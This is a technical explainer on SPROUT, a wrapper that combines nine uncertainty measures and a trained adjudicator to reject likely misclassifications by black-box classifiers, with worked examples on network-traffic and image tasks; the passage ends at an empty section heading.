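# Ensembles of uncertainty measures as a safety wrapper for black-box classifiers

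## Misclassifications, rejection and the safety wrapper

A safety wrapper is software that checks each prediction a classifier makes and withholds those that look likely to be wrong, without changing the classifier itself. A classifier is a trained model that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "normal" or "attack" for a record of network traffic, or "stop" or "yield" for a photograph of a road sign. In a car or an operating theatre, a wrong prediction can do harm before anyone notices it.

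The idea of letting a model abstain dates back at least to 1970, according to the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021). Machine-learning researchers call it classification with a reject option, or selective classification, while engineers of safety-critical systems speak of safety monitors. SPROUT ("Safety wraPper thROugh ensembles of UncertainTy measures"), a recent design from the University of Florence, computes several measures of how doubtful a prediction is and combines them into one decision to pass or reject it. *Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers* (Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli, 2023) introduced SPROUT, and *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2026) extended it to more kinds of classifier.

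### What a classifier returns

A classifier takes a data point, a list of numbers such as the pixel values of an image or the columns of a table (for example, bytes received per second). It computes one number for each class. In most classifiers these numbers are positive and add up to 1, so they serve as class probabilities; where they don't, the user rescales them. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability, written arg max p_i, where p_i is the probability of class i.

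Suppose a network traffic classifier with three classes returns scores of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 for one record, and 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31 for another. An ordinary classifier always picks the class with the highest score, so it labels both records as the first class and cannot return "don't know". A program that reads only the label cannot distinguish between the two predictions.

Hendrickx and colleagues identify ambiguity and novelty as two situations in which a model is at risk of being wrong. In the case of ambiguity, the classes may overlap, so that the same measurements go with different right answers, or the model may be too simple for the task, for example because it draws a straight boundary where the true one curves. More training data fixes neither problem. An input is novel when it is unlike anything in the training data. In the extreme case, every label the model can return is wrong.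 *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a driving model that learned its classes from a set of street scenes with no class for dogs and then encounters a dog crossing the road.

The top probability often falls when a prediction is wrong, but not reliably. Ferreira and colleagues list overconfidence among the main obstacles to using neural networks in critical systems, since a network can return a wrong class with a probability close to 1. Khokhar and colleagues cite a finding that a common family of networks does this almost everywhere far from the training data, where confidence should be low.

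Users of a black-box classifier can send it inputs and read the labels and class probabilities it returns, but they cannot see its weights, structure or internal activity. A company that buys a component from a supplier may well be in this position. SPROUT needs only a function that returns predictions with their probabilities, and Khokhar and colleagues point out that the common machine-learning libraries supply one as standard.

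Treating the classifier as a black box rules out checks on its internals, such as which neurons fire in a network or how long a path an input takes through a decision tree. In *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues expect that such checks could be very accurate and would add little delay, because they can run while the classifier is still working. But each check suits only a particular kind of classifier and may need extensive tuning. Although SPROUT treats the classifier as a black box, most of its measures still need training data before they can work.

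### From wrong outputs to missing outputs

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis et al., 2004) defines a content failure as one in which a component delivers information that deviates from what it should deliver. A misclassification is a content failure. The Florence papers call it an omission failure when a component delivers nothing where an output was due.

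Omission failures, where the classifier gives no label, are usually easier to handle than wrong labels. A wrong label has the same form as a right one, so the rest of the system acts on it. When a label is missing, the system can detect the gap and use a fallback that designers have prepared, such as braking or handing control to a person. Railway equipment already relies on detecting missing messages. Its components exchange messages in regular cycles, and the system treats a component as faulty if it sends nothing for many cycles in a row. A classifier that always outputs a label never triggers this protection, even when its labels are wrong.

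A safety wrapper turns as many content failures as it can into omission failures. The classifier first receives the input and returns a label and class probabilities. A detector inside the wrapper then takes the input, label and probabilities, and may query the classifier again on other inputs. The detector outputs yes or no, and the wrapper either passes the label to the rest of the system or sends a rejection instead. The Florence papers use "omission" in 2023 and "rejection" in 2026 for the same event. In SPROUT, the detector has two layers: the uncertainty measures, each of which produces one number per prediction, and an adjudicator that turns those numbers into a yes or no.

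Safety monitors for machines without machine learning tend to be simple, which helps make them reliable. Ferreira and colleagues describe a factory robot that must not run into people. Its monitor compares the robot's braking distance with the laser-measured distance to the nearest obstacle. No such rule is available for a pedestrian detector, because the laser cannot distinguish a pedestrian from a moving vehicle, and a car that stopped for every object in range would be of little use. A wrapper around a classifier therefore has to rely on indirect signs of error, and SPROUT itself contains trained models.

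A detector of this kind will make mistakes. Avizienis and colleagues name the two that any detecting mechanism can make: a false alarm, when it signals a failure that did not happen, and an unsignaled failure, when it does not signal one that did. A wrapper raises a false alarm when it rejects a correct prediction, and leaves a failure unsignaled when it accepts a wrong one.

SPROUT's evaluation measures whether the detector catches wrong predictions, as Ferreira and colleagues recommend for monitors of neural networks. Much research on these monitors has instead tested whether they flag unusual inputs. Ferreira and colleagues object that some unusual inputs are harmless and some familiar ones are not.

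### The four outcomes

A prediction is right or wrong, and the wrapper either passes or rejects it. The Florence papers assign a probability to each of the four resulting outcomes.

| | Right prediction | Wrong prediction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | α_w | ε_w | 1 − φ |
| Rejected | φ_c | φ_m | φ |
| Total | α | ε | 1 |

The bottom row describes the classifier alone: α is its accuracy, the share of predictions that are right, and ε = 1 − α is its error rate. The right-hand column describes the wrapper alone, with φ as the rejection rate. Three equations tie the cells to the totals:

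α = α_w + φ_c

ε = ε_w + φ_m

φ = φ_c + φ_m

The cell that matters most for safety is ε_w, the residual error, or the share of all predictions that are wrong and still get through. Two ratios measure how well the wrapper selects predictions to reject. The error drop, φ_m / ε, is the share of the classifier's errors that the wrapper rejects. The rejection precision, φ_m / φ, is the share of rejected predictions that were wrong. Either ratio means little without the other, because a wrapper that rejects everything has an error drop of 100%, and one that rejects only a single wrong prediction has a rejection precision of 100%.

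Terms and symbols vary between papers. Khokhar and colleagues give "coverage" as another word for the error drop. In selective classification, including in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024), coverage means the share of predictions that the model passes, 1 − φ. *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević, 2015) uses the same four outcomes but writes φ for "rejection quality".

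In a hypothetical case, a classifier makes 1,000 predictions, of which 150 are wrong. The wrapper rejects 120 predictions, including 75 of the wrong ones.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 805 | 75 | 880 |
| Rejected | 45 | 75 | 120 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The rejection rate is 12%. The residual error is 75 out of 1,000, or 7.5%, compared with 15% for the classifier alone. The error drop is 75 out of 150, or 50%, and the rejection precision is 75 out of 120, or 62.5%. Rejecting 120 inputs at random would have caught about 18 errors.

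The figures are realistic. Zoppi and colleagues wrapped SPROUT around a decision tree that classified network intrusions in the UNSW-NB15 dataset. The residual error was half the original error, and about 60% of the rejections were justified. α_w was 80.2%, compared with an accuracy of 85.2% for the tree alone.

A wrapper can pass or withhold a label but cannot correct a wrong one, so α_w is never higher than α. In the invented case, the number of right answers falls from 850 to 805. Accuracy among the passed predictions can rise, and here it is 805 out of 880, or 91.5%. People who report that rejection "improves accuracy" mean this second figure.

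### Residual error and the error rate among passed predictions

In the invented case, 75 of the 880 predictions that passed were wrong, an error rate of 8.5%. The residual error, ε_w, was 7.5% because it divides the same 75 errors by all 1,000 predictions. The error rate among passed predictions therefore equals ε_w / (1 − φ).

Traub and colleagues explain when to use each error measure. The error rate among passed predictions, which they call the selective risk, suits a patient who already has a diagnosis from the system and wants to know how likely that diagnosis is to be wrong. The residual error, which they call the generalized risk, is the chance that a case about to enter the system will end in an undetected error. They recommend the generalized risk for comparing methods across many rejection thresholds.

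The two figures can rank wrappers in opposite orders. Suppose a second, much stricter wrapper around the same classifier rejects 600 of the 1,000 predictions and catches 110 of the 150 errors. Its residual error is 4%, compared with 7.5% for the first wrapper. But 40 of the 400 predictions it passes are wrong, so a passed prediction is wrong 10% of the time, compared with 8.5% for the first. The stricter wrapper lets fewer errors through mainly because it passes fewer predictions overall.

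Which of the two wrappers is better depends on how bad a rejection is compared with an error. Condessa and colleagues propose a penalty of 1 for an error, ρ (between 0 and 1) for a rejection, and 0 for a correct answer that is accepted. The bare classifier's total penalty is then 150. The first wrapper's is 75 + 120ρ, which is lower if ρ is below 75/120, or 0.625. In general, a wrapper reduces the total penalty exactly when ρ is below its rejection precision, which is 0.625 here. The stricter wrapper's total is 40 + 600ρ, which is lower than the first's only if ρ is below about 0.07, that is, if an error is more than about fourteen times as bad as a rejection. That is true for some systems, but in others so many rejections would make the classifier useless.

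A wrapper that catches every error must reject at least as many predictions as the classifier gets wrong. Zoppi and colleagues came close to this limit with a logistic regression model, a simple statistical classifier, on a network dataset called SDN20. The model got 22.63% of predictions wrong, and SPROUT rejected 22.64% and let no error through. This is an ideal result for a wrapper, but it still left more than a fifth of the inputs without an answer.

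An operator can find the rejection rate by counting rejections, but measuring the other quantities requires test data with known correct labels. These labels are not available in operation, so the operator cannot measure the residual error of a running system, and the test figures hold only as far as the new data resemble the test data.

### Competing views on when to reject

The Florence group argues that several uncertainty measures, each sensitive to something different, are a better basis for rejection than any one of them. They also argue that a trained adjudicator can be used with new classifiers and datasets with little further work. Using a single score is more common. Hendrickx and colleagues found that most methods that reject based on the classifier's own output derive one confidence value from the class probabilities and reject predictions that fall below a threshold.

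Other researchers start from the error rate they are willing to accept. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes a method in which the user sets a target error rate for passed predictions and the probability with which the target must hold. The method then looks for a rule that meets the target while passing as many predictions as possible.

Another approach is to train the classifier and the rejection rule together. A rule added after training cannot influence what the classifier learns, and Hendrickx and colleagues note that the combination may not perform as well as it could. But joint training needs an algorithm designed for it, and it is impossible when the classifier is an already trained black box.

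Ferreira and colleagues take a safety engineering approach. They treat detecting wrong predictions as one part of monitoring, along with identifying the threats the system faces and deciding what it should do when the monitor raises an alarm.

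## The uncertainty measures and what each one detects

SPROUT has nine uncertainty measures, numbered UM1 to UM9. Zoppi and colleagues described them mostly in words in 2023, and Khokhar and colleagues gave formulas in 2026. UM1 and UM9 depend only on the input, and UM2 and UM3 depend only on the class probabilities. UM4 to UM7 use other classifiers trained on the same task. UM8 queries the classifier again on similar inputs.

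| Measure | What it computes | Value that signals doubt | Data it needs from the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| UM1, confidence range | Share of features outside their usual range | High | Inputs, and labels if available |
| UM2, highest softmax complement | 1 minus the highest class probability | High | None |
| UM3, entropy of probabilities | How evenly the probability spreads over the classes | High | None |
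| UM4, Bayesian uncertainty | Entropy of a Naive Bayes classifier's probabilities | High | Inputs and labels |
| UM5, combined uncertainty | Agreement with one checker, weighted by the checker's certainty | Low | Inputs and labels |
| UM6, multi-combined uncertainty | Average of UM5 over several checkers | Low | Inputs and labels |
| UM7, feature bagging | The same average over many copies of one checker | Low | Inputs and labels |
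| UM8, neighbour agreement | Share of similar inputs that get the same label | Low | Inputs |
| UM9, reconstruction loss | Error of a neural network in reproducing the input | High | Inputs |

"Labels" in the last column means known correct answers for examples from the task at hand. A company that buys a classifier without its training data can use only UM2 and UM3 at first, and must collect and label examples before it can use UM4 to UM7. Both papers count UM8 among the measures that need no preparation. It requires no model training, but it does search a stored set of training inputs.

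Some classifiers learn without labels, for instance by flagging data points that differ from most of the others. For these classifiers, SPROUT uses checkers that also learn without labels. Khokhar and colleagues give this as one reason the wrapper catches fewer errors on such classifiers.

### The input alone

UM1 is the fraction of an input's features that fall outside their usual range. For each feature j, the wrapper computes the mean m_j and standard deviation s_j over the training data. The usual range runs from m_j − w·s_j to m_j + w·s_j, where w is a setting between 0 and 1.

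SPROUT sets w to 0.9. The papers call w a confidence level, and the 2023 text describes it as the proportion of values that should fall inside the range. In the 2026 formula, however, w is a number of standard deviations. If a feature follows a bell curve, 0.9 standard deviations on either side of the mean cover about 63% of its values, not 90%. An ordinary input would then have a UM1 of about 0.37, and only a value well above that would suggest a novel input. Zoppi and colleagues print similar sample values for three predictions, with 0.22 and 0.32 for two right ones and 0.43 for a wrong one.

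When the training data have labels, the wrapper computes a separate range for each feature in each class. For each class, it finds the share of features that fall outside that class's ranges, and it keeps the lowest share. A single range for all classes can exclude values that are normal for a class. Suppose a feature is always 0 in one class and always 10 in the other, and the classes are equally common. The mean and standard deviation are both 5, so the usual range runs from 0.5 to 9.5. This range excludes both values that occur and is centred on 5, which never occurs.

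Because UM1 checks each feature separately, it misses unusual combinations of ordinary values. A height of 190 cm is common enough among adults, and so is a weight of 50 kg, but few people have both. UM1 also does not use the label the classifier returned, so an input that fits the second class perfectly has a UM1 of 0 even when the classifier puts it in the first class.

UM9 can catch odd combinations. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input after squeezing it through a narrow middle layer. SPROUT's default autoencoder has five layers of f, f/2, f/4, f/2 and f neurons, where f is the number of features. With 40 features, the network has to express each input in ten numbers and rebuild all 40 from those. It can do so only by learning how the features depend on one another, for example that taller people tend to weigh more. An input that breaks these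 patterns comes back distorted. UM9 is the Euclidean distance between the original x and the reconstruction x′:

UM9 = √( Σ (x_j − x′_j)² )

This distance has no upper limit. It tends to grow with the number of features and depends on their units, so a value that is alarming in one task may be normal in another. A feature with values in the millions, such as bytes per second, would dominate the distance unless it was rescaled first.

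UM1 and UM9 do not use the classifier's output, so overconfidence in the classifier does not affect them. For the same reason, they cannot detect errors on familiar inputs, and they raise false alarms when an input is unusual but easy to classify.

### The classifier's own probabilities

UM2 is 1 − max p_i. Its name refers to softmax, the function that turns a neural network's raw scores into probabilities. The 2023 paper defines UM2 as the highest probability itself but interprets high values as a sign of uncertainty, when they indicate confidence. Its sample values are evidently the highest probabilities, since they are 1.00 and 0.99 for the right predictions and 0.39 for the wrong one. The 2026 paper corrects the definition by subtracting from 1. The mistake should not have affected the 2023 results, because a trained adjudicator learns from examples whether high or low values go with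 errors.

UM3 is the entropy of the class probabilities, a standard measure of how evenly they are spread. With c classes, the normalised form is

UM3 = −( Σ p_i log p_i ) / log c

Normalized entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and 1 when every class has the same share. The formula in the 2026 paper leaves out the division by log c, but the paper gives the maximum as 1, which is generally true only after the division.

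For example, a network traffic classifier might have three classes: normal traffic, flooding attack (which overwhelms a server with requests) and port scan (which probes a machine for ways in). If it returns the probabilities 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05 for one record, UM2 is 1 − 0.55 = 0.45. For UM3, the terms −p_i log p_i are 0.329, 0.367 and 0.150 with natural logarithms. Dividing their sum, 0.845, by log 3 (1.099) gives 0.77. If the classifier returns 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 for a second record, UM2 is 0.03 and UM3 is 0.14.

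UM3 adds information to UM2 only when there are at least three classes. Probabilities of 0.55, 0.45 and 0 leave two classes possible, while 0.55, 0.225 and 0.225 leave all three possible. UM2 is 0.45 in both cases, but UM3 is 0.63 in the first and 0.91 in the second. With two classes, the highest probability determines the other one, so UM2 and UM3 can each be calculated from the other. Several datasets in the SPROUT experiments have only two classes, such as those on hard disk failure.

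UM2 and UM3 take very little computation and work on any classifier that returns probabilities. But if the classifier assigns a probability of 0.97 to the wrong class, both measures have the same values as they would for a correct prediction with the same probabilities.

### Other classifiers as a second opinion

UM4 is the entropy, computed as in UM3, of the probabilities from a Naive Bayes classifier. For each class, Naive Bayes multiplies how common the class is by how likely each feature value is within that class, as if the features were independent.

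That assumption makes naive Bayes overconfident when features overlap. Suppose two classes, normal and attack, are equally common, and a certain reading is four times as likely in an attack. Given that reading, naive Bayes gives "attack" a probability of 0.80, and UM4 is 0.72. If the table lists the same reading three times in different units, the repetition adds no evidence, but naive Bayes multiplies the factors to get 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. The probability of "attack" rises to 0.98, and UM4 falls to 0.11.

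Another weakness of UM4 is that it does not use the main classifier's prediction, so it cannot detect when Naive Bayes and the main classifier disagree. For example, if Naive Bayes gives "attack" a probability of 0.98 and the main classifier predicts "normal", UM4 is close to 0, which looks like certainty. UM4 can still identify inputs that are hard for a simple model to classify.

UM5 compares the classifier's prediction with that of a second classifier, the checker, which can be of any type. For labeled tabular data, SPROUT uses XGBoost, which combines many decision trees and does well on this kind of data. UM5 is positive if the two predict the same class and negative if they differ. In both papers, +1 means high confidence that the classifier's prediction is right, −1 means high confidence that it is wrong, and 0 means maximum uncertainty.

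The published formula does not fit this interpretation. In the 2026 paper, the size of UM5 equals the entropy of the checker's probabilities. But entropy is 0 when the checker is certain, so a certain checker would score 0 whether it agreed or disagreed, and values near +1 or −1 would arise only when the checker was close to guessing. The interpretation makes sense if the size is 1 minus the entropy:

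UM5 = +(1 − entropy of the checker's probabilities) if the two labels match

UM5 = −(1 − entropy of the checker's probabilities) if they differ

The sample values from 2023 weakly support the same conclusion. UM5 is 1.00 and 0.99 for the two correct predictions, and it would be strange for a good checker to come so close to guessing on both. However, the table is unreliable. Its entropy column contains negative numbers, although entropy cannot be negative, and its last three columns, for UM7 to UM9, repeat three earlier ones. Zoppi and Bargiotti's *SPROUT*, the library's page on the Python Package Index, explains how to connect a classifier but does not define the measures. The definition may also differ between versions, since piwheels' *sprout-ml* page lists ten releases between January 2023 and April 2025. The corrected formula is therefore an inference from the papers' explanations of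 what UM5 means.

UM6 is the average of UM5 over several checkers, and here the choice of formula matters a good deal. Suppose the traffic classifier labels a record as normal, and three checkers return these probabilities for normal, flooding and port scan:

| Checker | Probabilities | UM5, size = 1 − entropy | UM5, size = entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02, 0.95, 0.03 | −0.79 | −0.21 |
| 2 | 0.10, 0.85, 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.47 |
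| 3 | 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | +0.14 | +0.86 |
| Average (UM6) | | −0.39 | +0.06 |

Two checkers predict "flooding" with high confidence, and one predicts "normal" with low confidence. UM6 is clearly negative with the corrected formula, but slightly positive with the formula as printed, because the low-confidence prediction then outweighs the two high-confidence ones.

SPROUT computes UM6 three times for tables with labels, each time with a different group of checkers. The first group contains three fairly simple statistical methods, Naive Bayes, logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis. The second contains a single decision tree and two methods that combine many trees, random forests and XGBoost. The third contains four versions of Naive Bayes, which differ in the distribution they assume for the features. All four treat the features as independent, so they are likely to make many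 of the same mistakes, and their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four checkers that err independently. Averaging also hides disagreement, because one checker at +1 and another at −1 give a UM6 of 0, the same as two checkers that are both guessing.

UM7 applies the UM6 formula to many copies of a single type of checker, by default a decision tree. Each copy is trained on a different random sample of the training data, drawn with replacement and as large as the original set. On average, a sample leaves out about 37% of the examples. If the right label for an input depends on a few training examples, the copies trained without them will often predict a different label. A low UM7 can therefore indicate that there is little training data near the input. The name "feature bagging" is a little misleading, since it normally means giving each copy a different selection of features,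 whereas Khokhar and colleagues describe resampling the training examples.

The checkers all learn from the same labelled data, which are usually also the classifier's training data. If the data contain no examples of a class, no checker can return it. If the data contain systematic labelling errors, the checkers will tend to learn those errors too.

A checker is also of little use if it is too similar to the classifier. In the experiments with tables, XGBoost is both the UM5 checker and one of the classifiers that SPROUT wraps. Khokhar and colleagues avoid this overlap for UM6 on images by removing the wrapped network from the group of checkers. They describe no such exclusion for UM5, whose checker on images is VGG11, one of the six networks they wrap. When the classifier is also VGG11, agreement between the two is little evidence that the label is right.

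### The labels of similar inputs

UM8 takes the k = 19 training inputs closest to the new one. The wrapper has the classifier label each of them and computes the share that gets the same label as the new input. If 14 match, UM8 is 14/19, or about 0.74. A low value means the input lies close to a boundary between classes, where a small change in the measurements could change the label.

Other researchers test stability by changing the input slightly and checking whether the label changes. Khokhar and colleagues note that this is easier with images than with tables. A photograph with slightly altered pixels is still plausible, but a small change to a protocol number in a table can produce a record that makes no sense. UM8 avoids this problem by using real inputs.

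The reason given in the papers for using 19 neighbours is that a prime number prevents ties, though 19 neighbours can still split 9, 9 and 1 among three classes. Such ties don't affect UM8, because it is a share and no vote takes place.

What UM8 can detect depends on how closely the classifier has fitted its training data. If the classifier has memorised the data, it returns the recorded label for each neighbour. UM8 then in effect compares the prediction with the true classes of similar inputs, and can expose a prediction that doesn't match them. A classifier that is too simple may mislabel a whole region, including the neighbours, in which case UM8 is 1 for every wrong prediction there. UM8 also doesn't account for how far away the neighbours are. If an input is unlike the training data, all 19 neighbours may be very distant and still share one label. For such inputs, Khokhar and colleagues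 cite a different method, which rejects the prediction if the nearest training points are too far away.

### Confident errors

Predictions that are confident but wrong show most clearly why measures beyond UM2 and UM3 are useful. Suppose the traffic classifier labels three records as normal, each time with the probabilities 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01. Record A is normal. Record B is a flooding attack of a familiar kind. Record C is a type of attack that did not exist when the training data were collected. The table gives invented but consistent values for four of the measures, with 20 features per record.

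| | A: right | B: wrong, familiar input | C: wrong, novel input |
|---|---|---|---|
| UM2 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| UM3 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| UM5 | +0.82 | −0.79 | +0.90 |
| UM1 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.80 |

A wrapper that used only the classifier's probabilities would treat all three records alike. Only the checker flags record B. The checker can disagree with the classifier because different methods draw different boundaries between classes. For example, logistic regression separates classes with straight lines or flat surfaces, while a decision tree cuts the space into boxes, so one may correctly classify an input that the other gets wrong.

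The checker misses record C because it learned the same three classes from the same data, and it labels the new attack "normal" with even more confidence than the classifier does. But UM1 is high, because 16 of the 20 features lie outside their usual range, compared with 5 for record A. A harmless new video service might produce an equally high value, and a wrapper that rejected on UM1 alone would then block it too. The adjudicator that Khokhar and colleagues trained for tables with labels relied far more on the checkers than on UM1 and UM9.

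### Inputs that are ambiguous in themselves

There are some errors that none of the nine measures detects. Suppose 100 records have identical values in every column, and 97 of them come from normal traffic and three from a flooding attack. The best possible classifier labels them all as normal, with a probability of 0.97, and is wrong three times. A well-trained checker learns the same proportions from the same kind of data, so it agrees with the classifier every time, with a UM5 of +0.88. The input is familiar, so UM1 and UM9 are unremarkable. UM8 is high if the neighbouring records are also mostly normal.

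More checkers would not help, because the measures are calculated from the input and from models that are already fixed, so all 100 records get the same nine values. The wrapper can either pass them all and let three errors through, or reject them all with a rejection precision of 3%. Separating the two kinds of traffic would require a new measurement that differs between them, such as packet timing.

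Researchers call this kind of uncertainty aleatoric. It comes from randomness in the outcome itself, as with a coin toss. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data or a better model can reduce it. Record C is a case of epistemic uncertainty, since the classifier could have learned the new attack from suitable examples.

The two Florence papers disagree about which kind of uncertainty the measures capture. The 2023 paper says they quantify epistemic uncertainty and reveal almost nothing about aleatoric uncertainty. The 2026 paper says they typically reflect the total without separating the two, which is more accurate for UM2 and UM3. If an input is equally likely to belong to either of two classes, a good classifier gives the classes about the same probability, and UM2 and UM3 are both high. Aleatoric uncertainty is hard to act on when one class is much more likely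 than the others, as with the 100 records, because a single confident label is then right nearly every time.

In principle, a group of models can help distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty. If every model gives two classes a probability of 0.5 each, the doubt seems to lie in the input. If half the models are certain of one class and half of the other, the average is the same, but the doubt seems to come from what the models have failed to learn. A common method takes the average entropy of the individual models (the conditional entropy) as the aleatoric part, and subtracts it from the entropy of the averaged prediction to get the epistemic part (the mutual information). *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) finds this division incoherent in several respects. SPROUT does not attempt the division, which is not strictly necessary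 for a yes-or-no decision on a single prediction.

### Which measures work on images

In 2023, the Florence group used one set of measures for everything, including MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits. The 2026 paper concludes that four of the nine are poorly suited to images:

- UM1 treats every pixel as a separate feature with its own usual range. What a picture shows depends on how the pixels fit together, and a photograph of something entirely new can consist of perfectly ordinary pixel values.
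- UM4 relies on Naive Bayes, which assumes independent features, but a pixel usually resembles the pixels next to it. The method therefore counts much the same evidence many times over, as with the reading that appeared three times in the table.
- UM8 needs a useful notion of closeness. Two pictures of the same object can differ in almost every pixel if the object has moved slightly, so the nearest pictures by pixel values may show something else. The search is also slow with so many features.
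- UM9 could in principle pick out novel images, but Khokhar and colleagues consider it unreliable on complex ones, where an autoencoder may fail to reproduce even familiar content.

The image version of SPROUT nevertheless keeps UM9, along with UM2, UM3, UM5 and UM6. It also leaves out UM7. Khokhar and colleagues warn that UM7 takes too long with a complex checker, and on images every copy would have to be a neural network.

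Of the image version's five measures, only UM9 assesses the input independently of any classifier, and it is the one its designers trust least on pictures. The other four depend on the wrapped network or on its checkers. These are all pretrained neural networks that were then trained on the same photographs, so several of them could give the same wrong label to a picture of something outside their classes. The same problem arises with record C, but the image version has no dependable counterpart to UM1 to detect it.

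The adjudicator therefore receives a different number of values in each version of SPROUT. For tables with labels it receives eleven, because UM6 appears three times. For classifiers that learn without labels it receives eight, with UM4 and UM5 left out and UM6 computed for two groups of checkers. For images it receives five.

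## How the adjudicator decides whether to reject a prediction

The adjudicator turns the values it receives, whether eleven, eight or five, into one decision to pass or reject the label. Khokhar and colleagues list thresholds, hand-written rules and a trained classifier as possible adjudicators, and chose the classifier for SPROUT. The term "adjudicator" comes from fault-tolerant computing, where *Adjudicators for Diverse-Redundant Components* (Di Giandomenico and Strigini, 1990) used it for the mechanism that derives one correct result from the outputs of several replicated components. SPROUT's adjudicator has a narrower job because it never chooses a label.

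### The best rule for a fixed classifier

This section uses the penalties that Condessa and colleagues propose, which are 1 for an error that the wrapper accepts, 0 for a correct label, and c for a rejection (they write ρ). Everything the wrapper observes about a prediction is z, which in SPROUT is the list of measure values, and r(z) is the probability that a prediction with those values is wrong.

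Passing the prediction costs 1 with probability r(z) and 0 otherwise, so it costs r(z) on average. Rejecting it costs c whatever the true class is. The cheaper choice is therefore:

reject if r(z) > c

pass if r(z) < c

If r(z) equals c, the choice makes no difference. The total loss is the sum over all predictions, so a rule that makes the choice with the lower loss for every z also has the lowest total. Its average loss per prediction is the average of min(r(z), c).

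Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived this rule for an ideal classifier, one that knows the true probability of each class. A safety wrapper has to work with whatever classifier it is given. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that a threshold on the probability of error is also optimal for any fixed classifier. An ideal classifier with two classes is wrong at most half the time on any kind of input, so it should never reject if c is above 0.5. But a flawed classifier can be wrong nearly every time in some region, and rejecting can be the better choice there even if c is 0.9.

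As shown earlier, a wrapper lowers the total penalty when its rejection precision exceeds c, the penalty for a rejection. The rule applies the same test to each group of predictions with the same measure values, using r(z), the share of the group that is wrong. Suppose 40 of the 120 predictions that the first invented wrapper rejected had similar measure values, and only 4 of those 40 were wrong. With c = 0.25, rejecting the 40 adds 10 to the total penalty, while passing them adds 4. The wrapper's rejection precision of 62.5% is high enough to lower the total penalty, but passing those 40 would lower it by a further 6.

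If the classifier's probabilities were exactly right, the probability of error for an input would be 1 minus the highest class probability, which is UM2. The best adjudicator would then reject a prediction whenever UM2 exceeds a threshold c, and the other measures would add nothing. Franc and colleagues consider UM2 probably the most frequently used score in the literature. But *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that this single-threshold rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities contain estimation errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. SPROUT instead adds evidence from outside the classifier.

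### When another measure helps and when it hurts

Suppose 100 predictions have identical measure values, 20 of them are wrong, and c, the loss per rejection, is 0.25. The best rule passes them all, for a total loss of 20. If another measure splits them into a group of 60 with 2 errors and a group of 40 with 18 errors, the best rule passes the 60 and rejects the 40, which reduces the total loss to 2 + 40 × 0.25 = 12.

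If the new measure were pure noise, about 20% of each group would be wrong, and the rule would accept both groups with the same loss of 20 as before. The loss cannot rise, because the rule can always treat both groups as it did before the split. Since r(z) is the average of r(z, u) over the values u of the new measure, the average of min(r(z, u), c) is never greater than min(r(z), c). An informative measure does not always reduce the loss either. If it splits the predictions into groups with error rates of 16% and 24%, the decisions stay the same because both rates are below 25%.

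The same holds for ordinary classification. *Pre-Selection of Independent Binary Features* (2012) includes a short proof that adding a feature does not increase the ideal classifier's error.

All this assumes that r(z) is known. A real adjudicator has to estimate it from examples, and each new measure divides the same examples into smaller groups. Suppose every prediction has a 10% chance of being wrong and c is 0.25, so the adjudicator should accept every prediction. In a group of 100 examples, the observed share of errors will almost never exceed 25%. In a group of three, a single error makes the share 33%, and 27% of such groups contain at least one error. An adjudicator that used the observed share as its estimate of r(z) would reject every future prediction in those groups. Eleven measures, each sorted into low, medium and high, produce 177,147 possible groups.

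*The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) describes the peaking phenomenon, in which adding features can first lower a trained classifier's error and then raise it. *Rapid, Machine-Learned Resource Allocation* (2011) shows the later rise in a classifier that selects gamma-ray bursts for telescope time. The researchers added more and more columns of random numbers to the training data, with fresh numbers in each of 100 trials, and the classifier's selections got steadily worse.

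In 2023, SPROUT's adjudicator was trained on more than 13 million examples from only 29 datasets. The small number of datasets is a bigger problem than the number of examples, because examples from the same dataset share its peculiarities. Typical UM9 values, for instance, differ between datasets. If one error-prone dataset happens to have UM9 values between 40 and 45, the adjudicator may learn that this range signals errors. Examples from other datasets might correct this mistake, but more examples from the same 29 would not.

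### Learning the probability of error

To estimate r(z), an adjudicator needs only past predictions marked as right or wrong. Mark each wrong prediction 1 and each right one 0, and look for the number s that comes closest to these marks, measured by the average squared difference. For predictions with error probability r, that average is

r(1 − s)² + (1 − r)s² = (s − r)² + r(1 − r)

The second term does not depend on s, so the best choice is s = r. Franc and colleagues prove the general case. A sufficiently flexible model with enough data will therefore learn the probability of error, even though no single example shows it. The method needs no access to the classifier's internals.

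*Responsible model deployment via model-agnostic uncertainty learning* (Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum, 2022) uses the same kind of marks for a tool called the Risk Advisor. It consists of boosted decision trees, where each new tree corrects the errors of earlier ones. The Risk Advisor learns directly from the inputs of one task, such as the columns of a network traffic table, so each new task needs a new Risk Advisor. SPROUT's adjudicator receives only the measure values. These have the same format whether the original table had nine columns or 170, so a single adjudicator can learn from many tasks and then be used on others.

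### Thresholds, simple rules and a trained adjudicator

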